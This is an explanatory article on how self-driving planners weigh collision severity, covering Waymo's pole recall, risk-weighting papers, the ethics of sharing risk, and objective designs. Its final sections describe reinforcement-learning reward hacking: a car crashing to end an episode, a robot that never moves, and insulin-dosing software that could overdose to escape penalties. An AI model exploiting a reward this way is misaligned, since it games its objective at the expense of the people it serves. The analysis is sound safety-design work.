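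With one person in each car, the collision above would cause an expected 0.0156 deaths, or about $222,000 at the department's figure. Including nonfatal injuries would raise the total, but the designer would need values for those too.

Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change a planner's choices, so only the ratios between penalties matter. The ratios between small harms and grave ones need particular care. If a death is valued at $14.2 million and a bumper repair at $5,000, one death weighs as much as 2,840 repairs. A regulator may find that exchange acceptable when comparing two road designs, but a company would struggle to defend letting its cars put people at extra risk to save on repairs.

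### The pole in the alley

All these scales assume that the software correctly identifies what the car is about to hit. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024). The pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, not on a curb. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody.

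Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

- The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the object a "low damage score".
- The object was in the car's intended path.
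- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

The condition about the damage score implies that the car's software had detected an object, because an object it missed would have no score. The software apparently estimated that hitting the object would do little damage. The filing does not explain how the planner used the score, and it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

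A severity estimate lets the planner ignore a trivial original hazard instead of creating a serious induced one. Cars constantly encounter plastic bags, leaves and twigs, and a car that braked hard for all of them would risk rear-end collisions.

In an invented example, a planner gives changing course a penalty of 2 points, for delay and for passing closer to a wall. Hitting a pole has a severity of 20 and hitting a bag 0.1, and the estimated chance of hitting the object is 95 percent if the car keeps going. For a pole, the penalty for keeping going is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the car changes course. If the software gives the pole the severity of a bag, the penalty is only 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the car drives into the pole. Better tracking would not help, since it would only raise the estimated chance of an impact that the software scores as almost harmless.

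A learned severity estimate could fail on this pole because poles rarely stand in the drivable part of a road, so training may contain few examples that would correct a bad score. The software may also use only the severity of the most likely category. If it assigns an 85 percent probability to debris and 15 percent to a pole, it would use the severity for debris, which is 0.1. The expected severity is 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.1, which is enough to make the car in this example change course.

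It is also possible that the score was roughly right for a crash at 8 mph. The danger would then be in using one score per object at every speed. A pole does not give way, so a car that hits one squarely loses all its speed. *Factors related to severe single-vehicle tree crashes* found that the odds of a fatal rather than a slight injury rose with both the impact speed and the diameter of the trunk. Severity therefore depends on the whole collision, and a designer who scores it by object alone will get some collisions badly wrong.

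Even the type of object a car hits doesn't reliably predict how much harm results. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a crash in which a Waymo car ran over a hand truck and a vehicle had to be towed. In another report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, cardboard debris damaged a Waymo car.

Waymo updated the software's response to poles and added hard road edges to its map, and all affected vehicles had both changes by June 6. The map change should keep a car away from a pole even when the damage score is wrong. But it protects only against permanent objects that somebody has mapped, not against something like a chain that is across a driveway for only part of the day.

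Waymo's cars also had trouble with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with them between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without specifying which, so it is unclear whether severity estimates played a part.

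Developers can look for such errors before a crash by weighting each perception mistake by the harm it could cause. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for perception software, combines the criticality of a mistake with a severity score between 0 and 1, and gives extra weight to the worst case so that many good detections cannot offset one dangerous failure. A collision with a 50 percent chance of killing someone scores 0.8 for severity, and one certain to kill scores 1.0. This scale works for ranking mistakes, but a planner should not use it, because it rates certain death only 25 percent worse than a 50 percent chance of death.

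### Severity that depends on the point of impact

Two papers from 2026 include severity in the calculations a planner makes while driving. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. Its method covers each car with overlapping circles, for example one each for the front, center and rear. For each pair of circles, one from each car, it calculates how likely they are to overlap, given the uncertainty about the other car's position and heading. Each pair has its own severity, and the method averages the severities when several pairs overlap. The circles extend slightly beyond the cars' real outlines, so the method always overestimates the chance of a collision.

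Severity is crash energy multiplied by a weight. The researchers chose the weights themselves: 20 for a front hitting the center of the other car, where the doors are, 5 for a front hitting a front, and 1 for everything else. They tested the method on five simulated collisions between cars of 1,000 kg. When a car going 50 km/h struck a stationary one from the side, the peak risk was 121,000 in the paper's units for a blow to the doors, 107,000 for one near the front and 69,000 for one near the rear. The paper calls the drop from 107,000 to 69,000 a 64 percent reduction, but 69,000 is 64 percent of 107,000, so the reduction is about 36 percent. The differences are much smaller than the weights suggest, probably because the simulated software's estimates of the other car's position and direction were very uncertain.

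Including severity added almost no computing time. With three circles per car, a risk estimate took 0.430 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 0.422 milliseconds for the probability of a collision alone. Limited computing power is therefore a weak reason for a developer to ignore severity.

The weights are a bigger obstacle. In the fictional table for the Cruise taxi's crash on Geary Boulevard, a front-end collision counted as 100 and a side collision as 30, which gave an action threshold of 24 percent. Tolksdorf and colleagues weight a blow to the doors four times as heavily as a frontal one, and a blow near the rear only a fifth as heavily. With the rest of the table unchanged, counting the side collision as 400 raises the threshold to 81 percent, and counting it as 20 lowers the threshold to 17 percent. The right decision could therefore depend on whether the Prius would hit the taxi's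 doors or its rear wheel, a difference of a meter or two.

The energy formula is also flawed. The energy available in a crash rises with the square of the closing speed. The cars traveled at 15 and 5 meters per second in both tests, so the closing speed was 20 in the head-on test and 10 in the rear-end test, and the squares are 400 and 100. The paper's formula instead adds the squares of the two cars' speeds for the head-on crash and subtracts them for the rear-end crash, giving 250 and 200. This helps explain why its peak risks for the two crashes are so similar, at 330,000 and 310,000.

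Energy also depends on mass, so using it to measure harm understates the danger to people outside cars. By the paper's formula, a 1,000 kg car that hits a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together releases about a sixth of the energy it would release by hitting another 1,000 kg car at the same speed. Unless a planner gives cyclists a much larger weighting factor, it would rate hitting the cyclist as less harmful and therefore preferable. The paper tests only cars and suggests replacing its severity model with a more accurate one. An injury-risk curve for cyclists would be an obvious candidate.

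### Counting the risk to other people

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compares three objectives for a planner. An egoistic planner minimizes collision risk as seen from its own car, an altruistic one minimizes the risk as seen by other road users, and a collective one minimizes the average of the two. The two views of the risk can differ because another driver may be unable to see the automated car or predict what it will do. All three planners also try to follow their route at a set speed.

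The simulations covered 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 from recordings of a US highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the risk to its own car by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. At the T-junctions, its car covered almost the same distance, about 52 meters on average. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic planner's car turned in front of approaching traffic, while the cars using the other two planners waited.

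The altruistic planner did worst in total. It took on a lot of risk itself without making others consistently much safer, and at the T-junctions it ended up closer to other cars than the egoistic planner did. Designers therefore can't assume that self-sacrifice is the safe default.

The percentages refer to the planner's risk measure, so injuries would not necessarily fall by a similar amount. The study uses the same energy-based model of severity, and most of the difference between perspectives comes from uncertainty about movements, which the authors set by hand to low, moderate or high. The simulated drivers never react to the automated car, and the planner ignores collisions between other road users. It therefore leaves out an important induced hazard, in which a car stops suddenly and the driver behind brakes and is hit by a third vehicle.

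### Trading one person's risk against another's

Averaging risks across people assumes that the risks are comparable, which some ethicists and officials deny. In its 2017 report, an ethics commission convened by Germany's transport ministry put human life above property and animals, and ruled out choosing between people by age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable.

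The last two positions look inconsistent, but one can reconcile them by distinguishing between changing risks and choosing a victim. A planner that leaves a cyclist more room lowers one small probability of harm and may raise another, but it hasn't yet singled anyone out, as it would if it sacrificed an identifiable person to save two others. The distinction is sound, though the boundary is gradual. A 60 percent chance of hitting a particular Prius is still a risk, but imposing it is close to choosing the occupants as victims.

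A car that passes a cyclist while another car is coming has to be somewhere in the lane, and every position divides the risk among the people involved. Even if harms to different people have no common measure, as a more radical objection holds, a designer who refuses to choose weights leaves that division to default settings or training, where it is harder to find and correct. The objection does show that the weights deserve public scrutiny. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, note that human drivers make these decisions case by case, whereas a company builds one answer into all its vehicles.

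Even people who accept the comparison disagree about how to use it. Suppose one path gives a passenger a risk of 2 in ten million and a cyclist a risk of 10 in ten million, while another gives each of them a risk of 7 in ten million. The first has the lower total, but the second is more equal and better for the person worst off. In 2023, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp proposed a planner that combines four ethical principles to distribute risk fairly. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo replied that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles can conflict in some scenarios. Despite such conflicts, a planner can still minimize total risk while keeping each person's risk below a cap, though the designer then has to justify the cap.

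Fairness also matters for the worked collision, where people in the heavier car faced a fifth of the risk. A planner that had to hit one of two cars would choose the heavier one, penalizing its owner for buying a safer car. By the same logic, it would hit a cyclist who wears a helmet rather than one who doesn't. A designer can let the planner use only speed and the geometry of the impact. This would raise expected harm slightly in rare cases, but it would avoid penalizing people for protecting themselves.

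Critics of the debate argue that cars will almost never face a stark choice between victims. Suryana and colleagues agree that ordinary driving matters more, and they interviewed 18 experts about an everyday case. An automated car is behind a cyclist going half its speed, its passenger is due at an important meeting, and double yellow lines forbid crossing into the empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about obeying the law, and then balanced efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Designers can take an order of priorities from this, but not how much of one to trade for another or whose safety comes first. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, so the interviews are also a poor guide to what the public would accept.

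Public surveys have also produced mixed results. According to Suryana and colleagues, Liu and Liu (2021) found that participants favored cars that protect their occupants no matter what, and the Moral Machine project found that preferences vary widely between cultures. But Tolksdorf and colleagues cite research by Krügel and Uhl (2024) in which human drivers accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others. People may want a car they ride in to behave differently from one that drives past them. Even if a majority favored protecting passengers, the policy could still be unfair to pedestrians, who never agreed to it.

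Official values also change. In 2024 the US consumer safety agency began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and in February 2026 it returned to a single value, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A designer who had copied the 2024 values into a planner would have made it distinguish between people by age, which the German commission rejects.

A team can test how much its system's behavior depends on disputes over how to weigh different harms by replaying recorded scenes with several defensible sets of weights. If the car makes the same choice under every set in 990 of 1,000 scenes, the ethical disagreement affects only the other ten, which people outside the engineering team can examine one by one.

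## Writing severity into the objective

The same severity numbers can lead a car to take different actions, depending on how the objective uses them. In an invented example, a car on a busy road finds an object in its lane. If it brakes, a driver behind may run into it. If it swerves, it will almost always avoid a crash, but it may hit an oncoming truck. If it continues, it may hit the object.

| Action | Possible harms | Chance of any collision | Expected harm | Average harm in the worst 0.1% |
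|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2% chance of harm 50, 5% chance of harm 10 | 7% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Swerve | 0.2% chance of harm 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Continue | 30% chance of harm 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 10 |

A planner brakes if it minimizes expected harm, swerves if it counts all collisions equally, and continues if it minimizes the average harm in the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes. Over 10,000 such encounters, braking would cause 700 collisions with a total harm of 15,000, swerving would cause 20 with a total harm of 20,000, and continuing would cause 3,000 with a total harm of 30,000. Hard constraints and strict priorities can lead to any of the three actions, depending on the thresholds the designer sets.

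### One penalty for every collision

The simplest objective subtracts the same penalty C for any collision:

objective = progress − C × probability of any collision

Using a single penalty C for any collision requires no severity estimates, which is much of its appeal. When avoiding one hazard means risking another, the planner takes the path with the lower probability of any collision. If the three actions in the example make equal progress, the planner swerves at every value of C, so raising the penalty would not help.

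Researchers still use rewards of this kind. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) deducts the same large constant for hitting a vehicle, a pedestrian or an obstacle. Its system also learned to drive safely with that constant set to zero, as long as a collision ended all further rewards. But losing future rewards is itself a penalty, and it is no larger for a pedestrian than for a traffic cone. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a 3.2-second stretch of driving scores −5 if the car hits anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a meter. A car that could avoid hitting a child only by going 60 centimeters outside that area would score −5 either way.

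Choosing a braking method by collision count alone can favor the more harmful one. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, simulated three vehicles in a line. The leader brakes as hard as it can, the last vehicle does the same after a delay, and software chooses how the middle one brakes. Harm depends on the vehicles' masses and the square of the closing speed, and it includes collisions both in front of and behind the middle vehicle. In 5,000 test runs, a policy whose training had not finished collided in 3,737, compared with 4,263 for a formula that picked the best constant braking force, but the policy's average harm was 12.2, compared with 9.9 for the formula.

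Wang and colleagues also tested the obvious emergency response of having the middle vehicle brake as hard as possible. Over 10,000 runs, its average harm was 33.6, compared with less than 6 for the best methods, which combined learned braking with the formula. Full braking leaves more room in front but less behind. In one scenario, a learned policy sped up briefly before braking, which left more room for the vehicle behind. These results come from an extreme setting, with gaps of 5 to 10 meters at 40 to 49 mph. The vehicles also shared by radio how hard they could brake, information that a car in ordinary traffic would not have about the driver behind it.

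Some rewards account for severity only partly. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) uses a collision penalty of C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's own speed in meters per second. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 raises this penalty by half, while the Joksch curve would raise the risk of death sixteenfold. More seriously, a car that stops across a live lane and is hit at 40 mph receives the smallest possible collision penalty, because its own speed is zero. The paper draws C at random to fill a simulation with varied drivers, so it may not need realistic severities. But a designer who copied the formula for a robotaxi would penalize collisions after a stop like the Cruise taxi's only lightly.

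### Expected harm

A planner that minimizes expected harm can compare conflicting hazards directly, and it always produces a choice, even when every option is bad. But that choice can depend on the probability of a rare event, which is poorly known.

In the example, swerving's entire expected harm comes from the 0.2 percent chance of a head-on crash. If the true chance is below 0.15 percent, swerving becomes the best action. Suppose a team records 1,000 test swerves without a head-on crash. This would happen about 5 percent of the time even if the true chance were 0.3 percent, so the team can't rule out 0.3 percent with much confidence. Ruling out 0.15 percent by the same standard would take about 2,000 swerves in comparable traffic without a head-on crash. An error in severity has the same effect, since swerving is also the best action if the head-on crash should count as 700 instead of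 1,000.

This dependence is a reason to examine the estimate, but it doesn't make the other forms better. A planner that counts all collisions equally also relies on estimated probabilities, and it ignores how severe the head-on crash would be.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint takes a danger out of the trade-off. The planner looks for the most progress, or the least expected harm, among the actions that stay within a limit. Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to training:

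maximize J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the policy, J its expected total reward, D its expected total cost and η the limit on that cost. A common method turns the constraint into a penalty by maximizing J − λ(D − η), where training raises the weight λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is under the limit. The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet it while driving dangerously at a few intersections if it drives very safely on quiet streets.

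In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used this method with a cost based on the probability of a collision times its harm. The cost combined the average risk to everyone, the inequality between people's risks, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. They trained policies on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recorded data and tested them on 75 others. Without a risk cost, the average risk to other road users was 0.398 on the paper's scale. It fell to 0.158 when the cost was an ordinary penalty in the reward, and to 0.071 under the strictest constraint. This favors the constraint, although the standard deviation of the last figure was about as large as the figure itself, at 0.074.

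At two of the three limits tested, the full system also protected its own car better than a version that counted only that car's risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues found the opposite for their collective planner, so designers should not count on either result. Two simpler versions of Li and Okhrin's constrained method exceeded the cost limit during training, so writing a constraint into the training problem doesn't guarantee that the policy will satisfy it.

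A harder problem arises when two "never" constraints conflict. Suppose the designer in the invented example forbids any action with more than a 5 percent chance of a collision, and any action that could cause a harm above 100. Braking and continuing exceed the collision limit, and swerving could cause a harm of 1,000, so every action is forbidden. The car's behavior then depends on how the programmers handled an empty list of permitted actions. If the software repeats its last plan, the car continues, which has the highest expected harm of the three. If it triggers an emergency stop, the car brakes.

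The mathematical guarantees for constrained learning usually exclude this case. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the standard assumption that some policy can satisfy every constraint with room to spare. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the number of training episodes needed to guarantee zero violations grows with 1/ζ², where ζ measures that room, so halving the room quadruples the number of episodes.

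*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) covers impossible situations explicitly. For each situation it estimates the largest violation that would still occur under the best possible policy:

V(s) = minimum over policies of the maximum over time of h(sₜ)

The function h is positive whenever the car breaks the constraint. If V(s) is zero or less, the car can still comply. Otherwise, the policy should minimize the future violation.

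Deciding which violation is smallest again requires a severity scale. In the example, swerving exceeds its limit by 0.2 percentage points, braking by 2 and continuing by 25. A planner that compared these raw numbers would swerve, even though swerving risks the worst crash.

An estimate of V(s) is most useful early, while the car still has an acceptable option. Before the Cruise taxi began its left turn, it could have waited, which would have satisfied both a rule against frontal collisions and a rule against stopping in a live lane. Halfway through the turn, it may have had no way to satisfy both. A constraint that keeps the car out of such positions is more useful than one the planner first checks in an emergency.

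### Strict priority order

A designer can instead rank the rules. The planner compares two actions on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. If vᵢ measures how badly an action breaks rule i, then:

choose x over y if vᵢ(x) < vᵢ(y) at the first rule i where they differ

This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words by their first differing letter. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. Under a rulebook, no situation counts as infeasible, since a moving car has to do something even if every outcome is terrible. When two "never" rules conflict, the planner breaks the less important one, as little as possible.

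For this to work, each rule has to measure the degree of violation. Under a yes-or-no rule against hitting people, a car that can no longer avoid a pedestrian has no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as much as possible before an unavoidable impact.

The choice can depend heavily on how the designer words the top rule. If the top rule in the example is to minimize the chance of a harm above 100, braking and continuing both have zero chance of breaking it, and a second rule that minimizes all collisions then favors braking. If the designer lowers the cutoff from 100 to 20, braking has a 2 percent chance of breaking the top rule, so the car continues. If the top rule covers any collision, the car swerves.

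Ranking by fault creates a different problem. In one of the rulebook examples, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Its most important rule is to avoid collisions that would be its fault, so it hits the obstacle. That is probably also the less harmful choice if the obstacle is a box. But in the Geary Boulevard collision, the police found the Prius driver most at fault, so a planner with this ranking might accept a high chance of that side collision to avoid a slight chance of one that would be the taxi's fault.

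Strict priority also gives tiny differences too much influence, because exact ties are rare among estimated probabilities. Suppose the software puts the chance of severe harm at 0.0010 percent for braking and 0.0009 percent for continuing. A strict planner continues, accepting a 30 percent chance of a collision instead of 7. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows some slack ε at each level:

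Πᵢ₊₁ = the policies in Πᵢ whose score on objective i is within εᵢ of the best

Only these policies go on to the next comparison. Choosing ε means deciding how much extra risk of severe harm is negligible. This is still a trade-off, but it is easier to state and defend than a long list of weights.

Some engineers would prefer to get the same behavior from a weighted sum, which standard optimization software can handle. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out that no set of weights reproduces a strict order in general. Two plans can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on the top rule, so no finite weight can make that difference always outweigh the lower rules. Their planner rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and packs the levels into a single binary number, with the most important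 rule in the leading digits. Standard software can then minimize that number. The rounding also provides slack by removing many small differences, although two nearly equal violations may still round to different levels.

### Tail risk

Tail risk, or conditional value at risk, is the average harm in the worst fraction τ of outcomes:

tail risk at level τ = (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ VaR(u) du

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average of VaR(u) over u from 0 to τ, where VaR(u) is the harm that outcomes exceed with a probability of at most u. With N simulated outcomes, the usual estimate of CVaR is the average harm of the worst τN. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that CVaR equals expected harm when τ is 1 and approaches the harm of the worst possible outcome as τ approaches 0.

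In the example, the planner continues at every τ below 15 percent and brakes above it. Continuing avoids any chance of a harm greater than 10, but its total expected harm is twice that of braking. If the team believes that a harm of 50 is only five times as bad as a harm of 10, continuing is hard to justify. If the team dislikes the result of braking, the severity of 50 may be too low, in which case the team should correct that number instead of changing the form of the objective. Using tail risk makes more sense when the team doubts its highest severity numbers, or when it considers some harms too grave for many small benefits to offset.

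When this kind of planner can't avoid both of two hazards, it chooses the one with the milder bad cases, even if that one is much more common. If two constraints conflict, tail risk can rank the violations, but each violation still needs a severity.

A planner can also combine tail risk with the average. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks possible paths by their average outcome, minus a penalty for how much worse the tail is than the average, minus another for how much the outcome varies between predicted futures. If one leaves out the last term and converts the score to harm, it becomes:

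expected harm + λ × (tail risk − expected harm)

With τ at 0.1 percent, the decision in the example switches from braking to continuing when λ reaches about 0.036. A weight this small can change the decision because tail harms are much larger than average harms.

Training a policy on tail risk is also difficult. An ordinary reward lets the software evaluate a trip step by step, but Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that tail risk depends on whole trips and can't be broken down this way. Whether a trip belongs to the worst 0.1 percent depends on everything that happens in it. Their method restores step-by-step learning by adding a variable to the description of each situation. Tail training also wastes data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that the standard method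 discards every trip outside the tail, so at 0.1 percent the policy learns nothing from 999 of every 1,000 trips.

The few remaining trips may not include the crash that matters. If swerving has a 0.2 percent chance of a head-on crash, 1,000 simulated swerves will contain no such crash about 13 percent of the time, and the estimated tail risk will be zero. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses the shortage of extreme losses by fitting a curve to all losses above a threshold and extending it to the extremes. In tests on hedging financial risk, policies trained this way had lower losses in extreme scenarios than policies trained only on the observed tail. The method may not work as well for driving. Large market losses often resemble bigger versions of moderate ones, but even a thousand minor scrapes provide little information about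 the chance of a head-on crash.

Löhr and colleagues instead keep a range of plausible probabilities, which is wide where the system has seen few similar cases, and minimize harm under the worst of them. If the team's 1,000 clean swerves count fully as evidence, and a probability is plausible when it makes the data at least 5 percent as likely as the best fit does, the range for a head-on crash runs from 0 to about 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, swerving has an expected harm of 3.0, so the planner would not choose it over braking on that evidence alone. The method would also penalize any other unfamiliar action, even a safe one.

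### Reward functions that preferred a crash

A designer can check an objective before training by calculating how it scores a few simple trips. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this check to published research on reinforcement learning, surveying 19 papers and examining 10 closely. Nine gave enough information to compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays safely parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

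It is easy to set the penalty for a collision too low. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for a full trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 20 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway ends up with 30 points, while a car that stays parked gets none.

Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk of a crash each reward function would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same value:

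G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The indifference point is the value of p that solves the equation, where G is the total reward for a trip. If p is 0.9, the reward function favors driving whenever fewer than 1 trip in 10 ends in a crash. If a full trip earns 100 points, a designer who will accept at most 1 crash in 100,000 trips would need a collision penalty of about 10 million points.

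The researchers converted each indifference point to kilometers per collision and compared it with American drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. The researchers roughly estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, but an error in the estimate could hardly close a gap of that size. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game and was not meant to meet real-world standards.

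One argument for low penalties is that a policy crashes often at the start of training, so a realistic penalty would teach it not to drive at all. *DriveMind* (2025) partly supports this argument. It found that large safety penalties led to overly cautious driving, and that a reward consisting only of a collision penalty led to almost no movement. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The true objective then stays fixed, and the low penalty is only a temporary training aid. Their answer is sensible, but they left it to later work to show that such training succeeds.

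The test is still useful for newer rewards. Li and Okhrin give 25 points for reaching the destination and deduct 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Ignoring the terms for speed, progress and smoothness, a parked car scores 0, so driving scores better on average unless the chance of hitting a vehicle exceeds 71 percent or the chance of hitting a pedestrian exceeds 62.5 percent. In the full system, a separate constraint on risk is meant to prevent such driving. The comparison version without a risk cost learned only from the reward and posed the greatest risk to others.

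A designer worried about induced hazards should add a trip to the comparison in which the car stops in a live lane and another vehicle hits it. The original test doesn't cover this case, because its parked car is out of everyone's way. The designer should check that the new trip scores worse than a light scrape with the original obstacle. The penalty in Sisask et al. could fail this check, because it depends on the speed of the penalized car, which has stopped.

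Developers can automate some of these checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes software that searches a model of the car and its reward for counterexamples, such as cases where other rewards make up for a loss of safety. Developers can then correct the reward before training begins.

Rewarding or penalizing driving style can also distort an objective. In 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues found rewards for how the car drives rather than for the results. One paper penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists similar terms in later work, including penalties for abrupt steering. Such penalties are reasonable for comfort, but if they are too large, the car may respond too gently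 in an emergency.

### When the weights themselves are uncertain

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the weights until the trained car behaved acceptably. Weights chosen this way are good evidence of what the designers wanted only in the scenes they tested. If no test scene included a choice involving a head-on crash, assigning that crash a severity of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 would have produced the same behavior, and the designers would have had no reason to change the number.

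Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this observation into a method. Their software treats the written weights as a clue to the true ones. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior they produce in training)

The number β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, and the planner can choose the path that does best under the worst set in a sample:

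best path = the path that maximizes the minimum reward over the sampled weights

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid of dirt and grass. The designer's reward favored dirt over grass and did not mention lava, which was absent in training but covered 5 percent of the test maps. A robot that optimized the reward as written often drove into the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot usually avoided it, because weights that penalize lava fit the training behavior just as well as weights that ignore it. Both methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain type, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A car that classifies a utility pole as debris has much the same problem, and uncertainty about the weights won't help if the software confidently misidentifies the object.

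The same approach can be applied to the three-action example by calculating expected harm under several plausible sets of weights:

| Weights | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| A head-on crash counts 500 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A head-on crash counts 2,000 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| A minor collision counts 3 instead of 10 | 1.15 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| **Worst case** | **1.5** | **4.0** | **3.0** |

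Braking is best under only two of the four sets, but it is close to the best option under the other two, and its worst result is milder than that of any other option. A designer can still justify braking here without deciding how severe a head-on crash is.

Planning for the worst case can make a system too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also fails if the true weights are not among those the software evaluates. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes an alternative that favors actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights, but that criterion alone could select an action that is reliably bad.

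The result also depends on the choice of reference point. Worst-case planning needs one because adding a constant to the rewards under one set of weights can change which set is worst. Suppose the designer measures every action against continuing. Braking is then better by 1.5 under three sets of weights and worse by 0.25 under the last, so its worst case is a loss of 0.25. Continuing scores zero under every set, so the planner continues. If the designer measures against braking instead, continuing has a worst case of a 1.5 loss and braking scores zero, so the planner brakes.

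Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried using the robot's starting position as the reference, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. This was safe on their grid, though a reference based on typical training behavior worked better. In a traffic lane, staying put may be the induced hazard. A designer can avoid favoring any one action by comparing each with the best available action under the same weights. Braking then falls short of the best action by at most 0.5, continuing by up to 2.0, and swerving by up to 2.5.

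## Checking what training has taught the system to avoid

If a system can escape a penalty more easily than by preventing the harm, reinforcement learning will tend to teach it the easier way. A robot can avoid every collision by never moving, and a simulated car that loses points for delay can stop losing them by crashing, if a crash ends the trip. Both reward functions may look reasonable, so a reviewer has to examine the trained behavior as well as the functions themselves.

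### Ending the episode

Developers usually divide training into episodes, such as one trip or one game, and add up the reward within each. Nothing after the end counts, so ending an episode early gives a lower total than continuing would if the system is gaining points, and a higher total if it is losing them.

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* while training software to dose insulin for 30 simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The software chose a dose every five minutes and lost more points the riskier the patient's glucose level was. Too little glucose can cause coma or death, while too much damages health over time. Because the reward was always negative, the software could score best by ending the episode quickly, and an episode ended early only when glucose reached an extreme level.

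The researchers discounted future rewards by 1 percent per step. A steady risk score of 25, which corresponds to a mildly abnormal reading of 70 or 280 mg/dL, then costs:

25 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 25 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,500

If a massive overdose ended the episode with a loss of fewer than 2,500 points, it would score better under this reward than keeping a patient slightly unwell. Fox and colleagues therefore deducted 100,000 points whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. On six of the simulated patients, the share of trials with a catastrophic failure dropped from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

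Discounting also shrinks the penalty. A deduction of 100,000 points a day (288 steps) away counts for only about 5,500 when the software chooses the dose. The penalty was large enough here because insulin acts within hours, but a designer dealing with slower harm would need a larger penalty or less discounting.

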